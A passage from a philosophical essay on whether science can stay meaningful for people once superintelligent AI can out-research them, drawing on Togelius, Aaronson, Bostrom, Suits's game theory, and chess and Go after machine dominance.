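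People could serve as both a check and a reserve without working at the frontier of science. Airline pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators. A young mathematician could likewise work on a theorem that a machine has already proved, as long as she hasn't seen the proof. The problem would be as hard for her as if it were open, and a teacher could use the existing proof to show her where she went wrong. A pharmacologist could look for an error that an instructor had put in a report. Solved problems may even be better for training than open ones, because a learner can wait years for feedback on an open problem.

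Such exercises would need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after clearer warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform where they could record participants' screens. Young scientists would face the same temptation for years. Since doctoral programmes can't verify whether students have used AI, Heidari and Mohseni want them to test whether students can carry out the core tasks of their field themselves.

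Exercises are also limited as preparation, because instructors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a real fault in a superintelligence might look like none of these. If the machine wrote and marked all the exercises, students might learn its mistakes. Some students would therefore need to test its answers in a laboratory and work on problems without knowing in advance whether an answer existed. They still wouldn't have to find anything the machine had missed.

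A society that wanted this protection would need enough skilled people in each important field to question the machines, run essential services and teach the next generation. It would not need everyone who now works in research, and it would have no reason to hold back a machine's discoveries so that people could make them first.

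## Being needed, achievement and a meaningful life

Practice on solved problems could keep people skilled enough to question the machines, but many researchers also want to add to what humanity knows. *Please, don't automate science!* (Togelius, 2025) describes a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, whose members were explaining how they planned to replace people at every level of research. Togelius stood up and told them that what they were doing was evil. The room was full of researchers, most of them young, who loved their work and drew meaning from it, and he asked why the panel wanted to take away their chance to contribute.

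Togelius thinks expanding humanity's collective knowledge is the most meaningful thing people can do. Strong automation would leave them unable to contribute usefully, and he doesn't think they would find anything equally meaningful to do instead. He wasn't satisfied by a panellist's suggestion that people could carry on with science as a hobby, as they do with chess. He would rather wait longer for a cure for cancer than have machines take over science permanently. He makes the same argument about art, music and all other creative or intellectual work.

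Some people at the conference told him that machines would always need scientists, or that full automation was too far off to argue about. He hoped they were right. Others said that full automation was coming whatever anyone wanted. He called that cowardly, because society can decide how to use its technology. None of these replies addresses his claim about meaning, which is the claim that matters once machines are better at science than people.

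"Meaning" here covers several goods. A researcher may enjoy her work, exercise a skill, achieve something difficult, be the first to discover something, be useful, and belong to a project that will outlast her. Suppose a biologist spends three years working out how a bacterium resists an antibiotic, and a machine would have produced the same explanation in the same week without her. Her work may still give her some of these goods but not others.

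### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians have come closest to the biologist's position. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, none of them with AI. The count rose to 13 in 2026, and AI was used in every case.

A week after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". If he does prove one, he wrote, it will be for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification. He no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

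Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company. Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were angry and interrupted every slide with questions. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who cried on the night of OpenAI's October release and said the company had "annihilated" his field.

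Not everyone grieved. Xena (2026), in *To grieve, or not to grieve?*, a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, sorts colleagues' reactions into denial, anger, bargaining and depression, but describes waking up every morning excited about the future of the field. Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, distrusts the companies' motives but wants to be optimistic about a tool that helps people do mathematics. She writes that it was a bad week for human mathematicians if the purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems.

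These reactions are sincere but hard to use as evidence about meaning, because journalists and bloggers quote people with strong feelings, and the mathematicians were upset about several things at once, including jobs, credit and how the companies behaved. A guaranteed salary would comfort a student who feared unemployment, but not one who wanted humanity to need her theorems.

### Enjoyment and skill

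The biologist may have enjoyed her three years whether or not anything depended on them, because enjoyment requires only that the work interest her. But knowing about the machine could spoil that enjoyment. Xena describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma, a minor step towards a larger result, until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt. The student began to wonder what the point of it all was, even though the lemma was as interesting as before.

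Psychologists have found that motivation drops after people use AI for office work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments in which a total of 3,562 participants did tasks such as drafting an email or a Facebook post, with or without AI. According to Fortune (2025), those who had used AI and then worked without it reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. Dataconomy reports that they also felt more in control once the AI was gone, so a loss of control can't easily explain the boredom.

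The most likely explanation may be contrast, since writing an email without AI feels slow just after AI has written one. The experiments used short tasks that few people love and didn't test whether people minded being replaceable. Studies of students often find the opposite effect. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted learning raised university students' motivation, perhaps because quick, personal feedback made hard tasks feel manageable.

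The amount of the work that people keep seems to matter. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone and then another with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with it:

- The AI did everything, and the student only approved or rejected the results.
- The student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI drafted and edited.
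- The student and the AI worked together from start to finish.

The three groups took about the same time, but the students who could only approve or reject were the least satisfied. Their change in quality from the first story to the second was also 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than that of the students who worked with the AI throughout.

The students may have been unhappy partly because the stories were dull, and a superintelligence would write better ones. The rules were also unusually strict, since they barred the approving group from offering any ideas. Still, the result is a reason to think people might dislike research jobs that consist of approving a machine's proposals, even if they didn't care about being needed.

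There is little good evidence about scientists themselves. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied with their jobs. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* now carries a note with the university's statement that it has "no confidence" in the data.

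The same article quotes Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, who thinks satisfaction in his field is "way up" since AlphaFold began predicting how proteins fold. Researchers could move on to the harder question of how proteins work. This is one scientist's impression, and it concerns automation much weaker than a superintelligence, which would answer the harder question as well.

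People can exercise skill, as they can enjoy an activity, even when the result doesn't depend on them. A pianist who masters a sonata has exercised her skill even though better recordings exist. Togelius (2026), in *Advice for young researchers*, compares relying on AI agents to seeing a country only by flying between its big cities, while someone who walks or cycles takes longer but notices more. He says AI agents can now turn an idea into a finished paper, typically a solid but boring one that would once have been a respectable first paper for a doctoral student. He expects doctoral programmes in technical subjects to become more like art schools, where students develop their own style and taste in questions.

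Togelius also observes that students with the same AI tools still produce work of very different quality. This would stop being true if a superintelligence did the whole job better than any of them could. A good student would still be as skilled as before, but other people would have one less reason to want her skill.

### Achievement when a machine could have done it

An achievement has to produce something, so skill alone is not enough. In her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that every achievement has a difficult process and a product that the person competently causes. On her account, a process is more difficult the more intense effort it takes. A person causes the product competently only if she understands, to some degree, how her actions bring it about, which excludes flukes.

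The product of an achievement doesn't need to be valuable in itself. Standing on top of a mountain is no use to anyone, but climbing it can be a great achievement. Bradford thinks much of the value comes from exercising human capacities, especially the will and reason.

The biologist meets these conditions. Her work was hard, she knew what she was doing, and her explanation came from that work. The machine's ability doesn't make her three years of work any easier. If the machine left the problem alone because she was working on it, she also gave humanity the explanation, although humanity would have got it anyway. Similarly, a swimmer who pulls a drowning child out of a lake has saved the child's life even if a lifeguard was about to dive in.

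If the machine had published its explanation before she finished, she would have achieved less. She would still have worked out the mechanism herself, but she would not have given it to anyone who lacked it. Many people also think an achievement is greater when its product matters more. On that view, working out a known mechanism is a smaller achievement than discovering it, even if both take the same effort. So a product must come from a person's own work to count as their achievement, but it can count even if someone else could have supplied it.

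People can keep a job in research and still miss out on achievement. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe "achievement gaps", in which a machine helps to produce something good and it is hard to find a person who deserves much of the credit. They present these as the reverse of the better-known responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and it is hard to find a person to blame. A committee that approves a machine's top-ranked project has some part in the discovery that follows, but the machine did almost all the difficult work.

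Togelius has experienced a mild version of this. He has several half-finished projects that he will probably never publish, because his AI agents did so much of the work that he would have to study it before he could write it up. He calls this "understanding debt". On Bradford's account, Togelius's lack of understanding would count against calling these projects his achievements, even though he started them and directed the agents. An amateur who solves a century-old problem without help might achieve more than a professor whose machines solve a new one.

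### Being first

Only one person or group can be first to make a discovery, so if a machine makes it first, no human can. Aaronson saw this happen to a conjecture that bears his name. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis proposed a statement about polynomials which implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random data. Some researchers built whole programmes around trying to prove it. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model.

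Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes his reaction to the proof. He was satisfied that the conjecture was true, awestruck by the new world he was living in, and fatigued by more solutions than anyone had time to digest. He was also disappointed that machines got there before people, who he thinks would very likely have proved it with some more years. Getting the answer after waiting 17 years didn't make up for that disappointment.

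Being first appeals to people partly because the profession rewards it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of his final invited talk. He had already left academia to found a company, and he hoped a young mathematician would write up the theorem. He later realised that by claiming it he had removed anyone's incentive to do so. A profession can change its incentives, and Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematics to move away from an "ownership culture" that puts so much weight on priority.

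New incentives would not bring back the experience of knowing something that nobody has known before, though nobody could ever count on having it. In October the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that wants to keep the subject a human endeavour, condemned OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts and wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that people widely mocked this sentence. He compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those strange identities. Mathematicians have always beaten one another to results, and coming second gave them no right to complain about the other person's theorem. But a superintelligence would beat them to every result it chose to pursue.

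People could still be the first humans to understand what a machine had found. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof of his conjecture when he wrote about it, but four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an explanation. They must have been among the first to see why the conjecture is true. That might satisfy someone who wants to understand a result before other people do, but not someone who wants to have discovered it.

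### Being useful

Usefulness, unlike achievement, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Scientists usually make a discovery happen earlier, and seldom give the world something it would never have had without them. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not.

Suppose a drug saves 10,000 lives a year. If a chemist discovers it six months earlier than anyone else would have, she saves 5,000 people. If a machine would have found it an hour after her, she saves about one person, and if it would have found it a second after her, she saves about 0.0003 people in expectation. Her work and achievement may be the same in all three cases, even though her usefulness falls to almost nothing.

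In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines this happening to every human activity. He calls the result the post-instrumental condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people have to find other ways to spend their time. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure, with hobbies, art, conversation and spirituality, could solve this problem fairly well. Under deep redundancy, people don't even need effort for their private purposes. Tiny robots exercise people's bodies during sleep, and an AI edits their brains so that they know a subject without having studied it.

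Scientists could lose more than their salaries after superintelligence, because nobody would need their results. But unless brain editing could give people knowledge directly, anyone who wanted to understand how a bacterium resists an antibiotic would still have to study it. Their effort would add to their own knowledge, though it would add nothing to the world's. A superintelligence might eventually invent such editing, and then even a student's effort would be optional.

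Some philosophers think a meaningful life requires being useful in some way. Hammerton summarises Thaddeus Metz's theory as requiring a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia wouldn't meet this requirement. He replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and asks why that isn't enough. He also thinks that immense pleasure, beauty and absorbing artificial challenges could make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning.

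Bostrom's reply also doesn't address Togelius's concern. The biologist could meet Bostrom's standard by admiring the bacterium's defences all her life, but she would be appreciating knowledge rather than contributing to it, as Togelius wanted people to do.

People might be able to arrange to be useful to one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one of Bostrom's suggestions, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The pledge gives the climber a purpose, and the climb saves the other person from sadness. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky. A better suggestion concerns a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which no machine can do for them.

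### Mattering to someone

The grandmother's wish is less artificial than the pledge because she didn't make it to give her grandchildren something to do. It also shows that a person can matter a great deal to a few people without changing anything for the rest of the world.

A scientist matters to the whole outcome if humanity would learn less, or learn more slowly, without her. She matters locally if a particular group would be worse off without her. The biologist did not matter to the whole outcome, since the machine would have produced the same explanation in the same week. But without her, her laboratory might have closed, a student might never have taken up biology, and a colleague might have missed their arguments over lunch. After superintelligence, people who want only local importance could still have plenty of it, but those who need to make a practical difference to the world at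 large probably could not.

When researchers describe science as a shared project, they often have both kinds in mind. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later mathematicians would add theorems to his own. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes were writing to him and they were on the same quest, two thousand years apart. Thompson calls science a conversation as well as a craft, and thinks the mathematicians are grieving because machines have interrupted that conversation.

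In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration that makes a related complaint, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They write that the profession's most precious resources are students and ideas, and that looking after both takes time and human interaction. Supervisors often choose a problem mainly to develop a student's skills. New ideas pass through talks, discussions and simplifications until they reach a textbook that any student can follow. They fear that the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians will break if companies publish machine results faster than willing mathematicians can take them in.

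People can keep this chain going without making the discoveries, by learning ideas, explaining them to one another and training successors, and each person matters to her neighbours in the chain. But Archimedes' prediction was about people who make discoveries. If machines added every new theorem, mathematicians would be more like musicians who keep an old repertoire alive than like the discoverers he hoped for. Strogatz could still feel close to Archimedes while reading him, but he would no longer be adding to the same body of discoveries.

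Better machines could take away even local importance. A superintelligence could explain the bacterium to the biologist's students more clearly than she does, and it would never be tired or busy. Students who came only for the explanation would no longer need her, but a better explainer would be no substitute for those who also came to work something out in her company. Families ask a daughter to speak at her mother's funeral for a similar reason, even when a professional would write a better speech. While a research group still needs its members for results, it's hard to tell how much of its life depends on having those particular people and how much a machine could replace.

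Togelius's *Making AI Political*, posted three weeks after his account of the protest, makes a smaller demand than the protest did. He writes that most people want others to recognise their skills and want to feel that society depends on them in some way, "however small". A good teacher or a reliable member of a seminar could have both without discovering anything. The protest demanded that people go on advancing human knowledge, and far fewer people are important in that way.

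### Life without being needed

Only about one person in a thousand is a researcher. The rest find meaning in other things, such as family, friendship, faith and other work. If science were the most meaningful thing people can do, nearly everyone would already be missing out on it, yet most of them don't seem to mind. This is a strong objection to Togelius's belief that science ranks above everything else, which he states but doesn't defend. He can give up that belief and still argue that researchers would lose something important to them.

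He could also point out that superintelligence would threaten other sources of meaning at the same time. If it made biologists redundant, it could do the same to accountants, translators and engineers, so a biologist could not simply find useful work in another profession. She would still have her children and friends, so the objection works best for goods that never depended on being the most capable. It works less well for the satisfaction of doing a job that somebody needs done.

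Astral Codex Ten also replies that most people already make no unique contribution to the world and just get by. But a person can be replaceable because someone else could do their job, or because no human has to do it. If a nurse resigns, the hospital can hire another, so no patient depends on her in particular. The hospital still needs someone to do her job, and while she does it, another nurse is free to work elsewhere. After superintelligence, a machine could do the job, so her work would no longer free another nurse. The reply is right that most people are replaceable, but they could still lose something if no human had to do their jobs.

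People might adapt to not being needed. Many religious believers find purpose in their work although they believe in a God who could do all of it better. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because these believers usually think that God has left the work to them. If they don't feed a hungry neighbour, the neighbour may go hungry. Once a machine has solved a problem, there is nothing left for people to do. The believer's situation is closer to one in which the machine leaves problems unsolved on purpose, which raises difficulties of its own. People who lose their faith may be a better comparison. Believers often expect that life without God would be meaningless, but those who stop believing often still find meaning in life.

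Much of the grief that mathematicians felt in 2026 would probably ease as people adapted. Those mathematicians had trained for decades to do work that turned out not to require them, whereas later students would know this before they started. Aaronson's 13-year-old daughter has already joked that she has maybe two more weeks to become a mathematician.

Whether people who had adapted would have lost anything depends on the theory of well-being. Hedonists would see no loss if life stayed as pleasant, and desire theorists would see none if people had stopped wanting to be useful. If well-being consists of a list of objective goods that includes contributing to human knowledge, these people would be missing one of those goods without noticing. They would have lost less if the list included only knowledge and achievement, since they could still understand the world and do difficult things in it.

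## Science pursued as a game

The panellist who told Togelius that people could carry on with science as a hobby was repeating an idea that philosophers had already developed. Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) asks whether an idle life could be better than an industrious one. The book is a dialogue led by the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, which starves in winter because it refuses to work. The Grasshopper argues that people work only to secure things such as food, and try to give up as little leisure for them as they can. Complete success would therefore end the need for work, and an ant that kept storing grain after technology had abolished winter would look absurd.

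*Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) collects the details of Utopia, the world without winter that Suits describes by the end of the book. Machines read people's minds and supply whatever they wish for, and people "have acquired all the knowledge there is". Suits thought the only occupation left would be playing games, and he expected scientific research to become one of them.

### The parts of a game

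Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which fit golf and also fit the biologist who studies a bacterium's resistance by hand when a machine has the answer:

| Part of the definition | Golf | Research by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The ball is in the hole | She knows how the bacterium resists the drug |
| Permitted means | Hitting the ball with clubs | Her own experiments and reasoning |
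| Rules against easier means | No carrying the ball to the hole | No asking the machine |
| Acceptance of the rules because they make the activity possible | Without them there is no golf | Without them there is no investigation |

Suits calls the goal "prelusory", meaning "before the game", because anyone can describe it without mentioning the rules. A ball can be in a hole even if nobody has ever played golf. The biologist's prelusory goal has to be knowing the explanation herself, since humanity already has it. Her obstacles are unnecessary because she could reach that goal much faster by reading the machine's answer. If she wants to *discover* the mechanism, reading wouldn't count, but that goal isn't prelusory because it already includes the rules, just as winning at golf means more than getting a ball into a hole.

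Deciding which means to permit is harder. The biologist might use statistical software, have a robot run her experiments, or ask the machine whether her latest hypothesis is close. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes Suits's view that the lines in a game aren't really arbitrary, because where they fall affects how good the game is. The biologist still has a problem to solve if the machine only washes the glassware, but if it also suggests the hypotheses, she is left mostly with laboratory chores.

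The rules must also forbid an easier method that is available. Biologists today aren't playing a game, because they have no superintelligence to ignore. But research could become a game long before everything was known, because the question can be one nobody has answered, as long as the machine could answer it sooner. If the machine's time were so scarce that a biologist saved some of it by doing the research herself, she would be working rather than playing.

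Carlson and Bolt explain in *Grasshopper Theology* that players can have other motives as long as they also accept the rules for the sake of the activity. A professional golfer may want prize money and still be playing. But a student who practises on solved proofs only so that she can check a machine's work is not playing, because she would drop the exercise if a pill could give her the same skill.

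Suits thought people could play a game without realising it. Yorke retells Suits's story of a businessman who discovers that he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business for the fun of competing. A university that always found some practical reason not to consult the machine might also be playing without realising it.

The definition doesn't require anyone else to go without the answer. The biologist can't ask the machine, but a hospital can still use the machine's explanation to treat its patients. Her game would be indefensible if those patients had to wait for her to finish.

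### Striver and Seeker

Suits tests the definition on two residents of Utopia. John Striver has tired of leisure and wants to build houses, although he could have any house by wishing for it. William Seeker wants to find truths, although all of them are on record. For Suits, Striver cares more about building than about having a house, just as a golfer cares more about playing than about getting balls into holes. Seeker likewise refuses to look up the answers because he wants to find them himself. Yorke calls such activities games by default, because people once did them out of need and they became games when the need disappeared. His examples from the book include mending a sink, scientific research and philosophy.

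Striver's and Seeker's cases are less alike than Suits suggests. Striver can already live in a house as good as the one he will build. Seeker can't already have the understanding he is looking for, because he has yet to learn what is on record. He could read it instead of discovering it himself, but he would still have to study, and if Srivastava is right that each mind has to rebuild its own understanding, some of that work would be necessary even in Utopia. Seeker's obstacles are unnecessary only to the extent that discovery is harder than study.

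Yorke doubts that philosophy can be a game with a definite end, since it's unclear how anyone would know they had finished. Seeker can find out by comparing his answer with the machine's, which is on record. This also gives him an advantage over today's scientists at the frontier, who may spend a career on a mistake and never find out.

### Hard means to a trivial end

Suits did little to explain why a life of games would be good. Carlson and Bolt quote the philosopher of sport Scott Kretchmar, who says that Suits never seriously defended this vision. Thomas Hurka supplied part of that defence in a 2006 paper, "Games and the Good", and John Danaher applied it to a world without work in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

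Hurka's first argument compares achievement with knowledge. Newton's law of gravity is worth more than a list of facts about falling objects because it explains many facts at once. Hurka thinks achievement is the practical counterpart of this kind of knowledge, so reaching a goal through a complex series of steps, each serving a later one, is worth more than reaching it in a single step. Suppose one chemist gets a molecule by pressing a button, and another makes the same molecule in twelve reactions, choosing each so that the next will work. The second chemist has achieved more. The value comes from how the steps fit together, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the molecule.

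His second argument starts from Aristotle, who distinguished activities that are complete in themselves from activities that aim at a result, and thought the first kind better. Games combine the two. A golfer aims at a result, but the result is worthless, so any value the game has must lie in playing it.

These arguments lead to different conclusions about science. The first implies that research is an excellent game, perhaps better than golf, because it is intricate and also produces the explanatory knowledge that Hurka values. The second implies that the desire for this knowledge makes the game harder to keep playing. Danaher observes in the IEET essay that intellectual activities often have a valuable goal in the background, such as a true insight, which can come to matter more than the activity. A golfer isn't tempted to carry the ball to the hole, because he doesn't want it there for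 its own sake, but Seeker wants to know the truth, and the more he wants it, the stronger his reason to look it up.

Hurka holds that success in a game is worth less than success in an equally hard activity that "produce[s] a great good or prevent[s] a great evil", because a game's goal is trivial. He ranks medical researchers above athletes for this reason.

Danaher starts from a version of Metz's theory in which people give their lives meaning by promoting the good, the true and the beautiful. Automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world, so they might receive cures and discoveries without contributing to them. Games would remain open to them, and Hurka's arguments show that these would be worth something. Danaher suggests that people need not despair at losing activities better than games, because those activities make most sense in an imperfect world,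 where people suffer and are ignorant.

This argument is convincing about suffering. Nobody would preserve cancer so that oncologists could matter, and a researcher who had spent twenty years seeking a cure should still be glad if a machine produced one that worked. The argument is less convincing about ignorance, because people in Danaher's world would still have to learn what the machine had discovered, so they would have a reason to pursue the truth, though not by making discoveries themselves.

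### Whether play is enough

Togelius could accept everything Hurka says, since both think that play is worth less than equally difficult work with an important result. They would disagree about which alternatives to compare. If strong automation has already happened, a scientist can choose between playing and not playing, and playing looks attractive. Togelius is speaking before it happens, when society can still decide against it, so he would compare science as a hobby with the scientific work that people could still keep.

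Someone might also object that people could read novels or lie in the sun instead of playing games. Carlson and Bolt report two replies. Doug McLaughlin argues that people need problems of just the right difficulty to have something meaningful to do, and that games provide them. Deborah Vossen argues that games stay interesting for longer, since newcomers to Utopia would eventually tire of travel and sunbathing. Both replies plausibly apply to scientists, who have often chosen a hard problem over an easier life, though people differ in how much difficulty they enjoy.

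Even a problem of the right difficulty might feel pointless if nothing followed from solving it. If the biologist is stuck for six months and accepts a hint from the machine, then accepts another the next time, the hints offset the difficulty that the rules add, and she could have just read the answer. Her effort is a challenge only if the rules leave her a real chance of spending three years on the problem and failing.

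Science pursued as a game can matter to the people doing it even if nothing else depends on the result. Chess players can be miserable for days after losing a game with no prize, because they were really trying to beat a real opponent and might have won. Consequences outside the game would add another reason to care, and people who need that reason, as Togelius does, won't find it in a game.

Yorke thinks that Suits's Utopia fails on its own terms. Suits tells his readers to start inventing wonderful new games now, in case people run out of things to do in Utopia. That advice would be unnecessary if old occupations such as carpentry and science, pursued as games, could keep Utopians happy for ever. Yorke infers that Suits must have thought these "games by default" were insufficient, and that his ideal must depend on games that people design for the purpose. But Suits never describes one,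 and Yorke rules out many familiar candidates, including chess, because people with unlimited time and complete knowledge would exhaust them. He concludes that people today can't know what Utopian games would be like, because the culture that plays them would be too foreign. They therefore have no good reason to believe that playing such games is the ideal of existence.

Yorke is too quick to call a game boring. A game that would eventually bore someone can still occupy them for decades, and they can then move on to another. Even when a machine has solved a game, people may be unable to memorize the solution. Yorke's main argument is stronger, but it only opposes the claim that a life of playing games is the best possible life. Even if that claim is false, a biologist can reasonably want to spend her weekdays studying bacteria and her evenings with her family.

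Yorke keeps a version of the ideal as a guide to designing better games today. In *Utopia and the meaning of life*, Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort (2019) also treat Utopia as a tool for thinking about how to live, and they take its lesson to be that people should look for challenges to overcome for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Sport* lists Hurka and Yorke among the supporters of Suits's claim, although Hurka thinks games are a lesser good and Yorke accepts the claim only after rebuilding it.

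### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go offer some evidence about how people behave when machines surpass them at something they love. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. Within a few years, programs played both games far better than any human.

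People did not give up chess when computers surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures overstate the number of players, since many accounts are idle and some people have several. The growth also owed a lot to the pandemic, online streaming and *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television drama about a chess prodigy. The figures therefore show that a game can flourish despite strong machines, but not that the machines attract players. Go has fared worse in Japan, where the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, and AlphaGo's fame did not reverse the decline.

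Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived, according to a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues. The researchers analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's choice. After superhuman AI arrived, professionals also played more moves that nobody had played in that position before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

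Some of the improvement may be imitation, because a program did the marking and a player who had memorised a program's usual openings would score well without understanding them. But the increase in novelty, and the fact that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles, suggest that the machines also freed players from habits that generations of teachers had passed on.

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat, and he later said that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professionals' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. Still, his explanation makes sense. An amateur who never expected to be the best loses nothing when a computer becomes the strongest player, but a champion may have spent his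 childhood trying to reach that position. Similarly, the scientists who most wanted to work at the frontier might be the least willing to continue once AI is ahead of them.

A game of this kind would also need policing, as chess does. Chess tournaments forbid players to consult a program and search them for phones, because a cheat with a hidden device could beat the world champion. Cheating would be easier for a biologist who was trying to make discoveries without AI, since her game would last for years and she would have the AI at home. Suits defines a cheat as someone who wants the goal but ignores the rules, which describes a scientist who secretly reads the answer and then claims to have discovered it. She would have a reason to do this if other people awarded jobs or prizes for winning, but not if she played only for herself.

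### Where science differs from chess

Chess remained the same activity after Deep Blue because the contest was always the point, and two people can still have one. Most research has had a point beyond itself. Societies paid biologists to learn how bacteria resist drugs, and most biologists wanted to find out something that nobody knew. When a machine supplies the answer, societies get what they wanted, but biologists can no longer be the first to find it, so science would survive as a different activity.

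Chess players can also start again. Yorke quotes Suits on Alexander the Great, who had run out of worlds to conquer but "could have given it all back and started over", as players do with chess pieces. But once the biologist knows how the bacterium resists the drug, she can't give that knowledge back and try to discover it again.

The biologist would have plenty of problems to work on but too few people to share them with. If each problem took her three years, she would get through about 13 in a 40-year career, and the machine's record would contain millions. A chess player can discuss yesterday's game with anyone, but the biologist would have to avoid every colleague who had read the answer. A careless remark at lunch could end three years of work. Scientists today routinely hold conferences on unsolved problems, but hers would need an audience that had agreed not to look up the answer.

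Finding a suitable level of difficulty is another problem. Chess uses ratings to pair people who are about equally strong. In the Elo system, a player with rating *A* who faces an opponent with rating *B* can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player rated 400 points below her opponent expects about 0.09, and would soon want an easier game. Nature doesn't adjust itself to the investigator in this way, and most research questions are far too easy or far too hard for a given person. A superintelligence could help here, by choosing a solved question that this biologist had an even chance of answering in three years. Seeker might then get better problems than any scientist has now.

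Teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad compete on problems that the organisers have already solved, and nobody thinks the contest is a sham. The answers stay secret until it is over, everyone knows the rules, and the competitors want to test themselves against one another. Organisers could set longer contests for adults, such as a year-long race between laboratories to explain something a machine had already worked out, with the machine's answer kept sealed.

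But the olympiad takes two days, and many of its competitors have regarded it as preparation for research on questions that nobody could answer. A whole career of such contests would be harder, because they would have to keep caring about results that they knew the world did not need. Mitchell quotes the end of Suits's story, in which the Utopians can't manage this and persuade themselves that "the carpentry game and the science game" are necessary work.

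## Simulated involvement

Suits's Utopians still exercise skill and may enjoy themselves, so it isn't obvious how much their false belief harms them. Comparing five versions of one career can help clarify this. In each, a biologist spends five years researching how an enzyme works.

1. The question is open. Nobody knows how the enzyme works. A machine could find out, but its owners have agreed to leave the question to people, and the biologist knows this.
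2. The answer is sealed. A machine has worked it out, and the biologist and her colleagues have agreed that nobody will read the answer until she finishes.
3. The answer is hidden. A machine has worked it out, but its operators tell everyone that the question is open.
4. The laboratory is fake. The instruments show her invented data, her colleagues are actors, and the mechanism she finds isn't how the enzyme works.
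5. The signature is empty. Machines do the research and she signs off their results, including one on this enzyme. The results come out on the same day whether she signs or not.

| | Does she use her skill? | Is she right about her role? | Has she consented? | What depends on her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether anyone learns the answer while the question stays reserved |
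| Sealed answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether people learn the answer while the seal holds |
| Hidden answer | Yes | No | No | Whether people learn the answer while the secret lasts |
| Fake laboratory | Yes, on invented data | No | No | Nothing outside the laboratory |
| Empty signature | Hardly | Only if someone has told her | Only if someone has told her | Nothing |

When the answer is hidden, the biologist has as much effect as when it is sealed, because people learn from her how the enzyme works. Her only mistake is about why they had to wait. The biologist who knows that her signature changes nothing is right about her role but has no effect. To be meaningfully involved, a person must make a real difference and understand correctly what it is. The biologist does both only when the question is open or the answer is sealed.

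### What the biologist gets out of it

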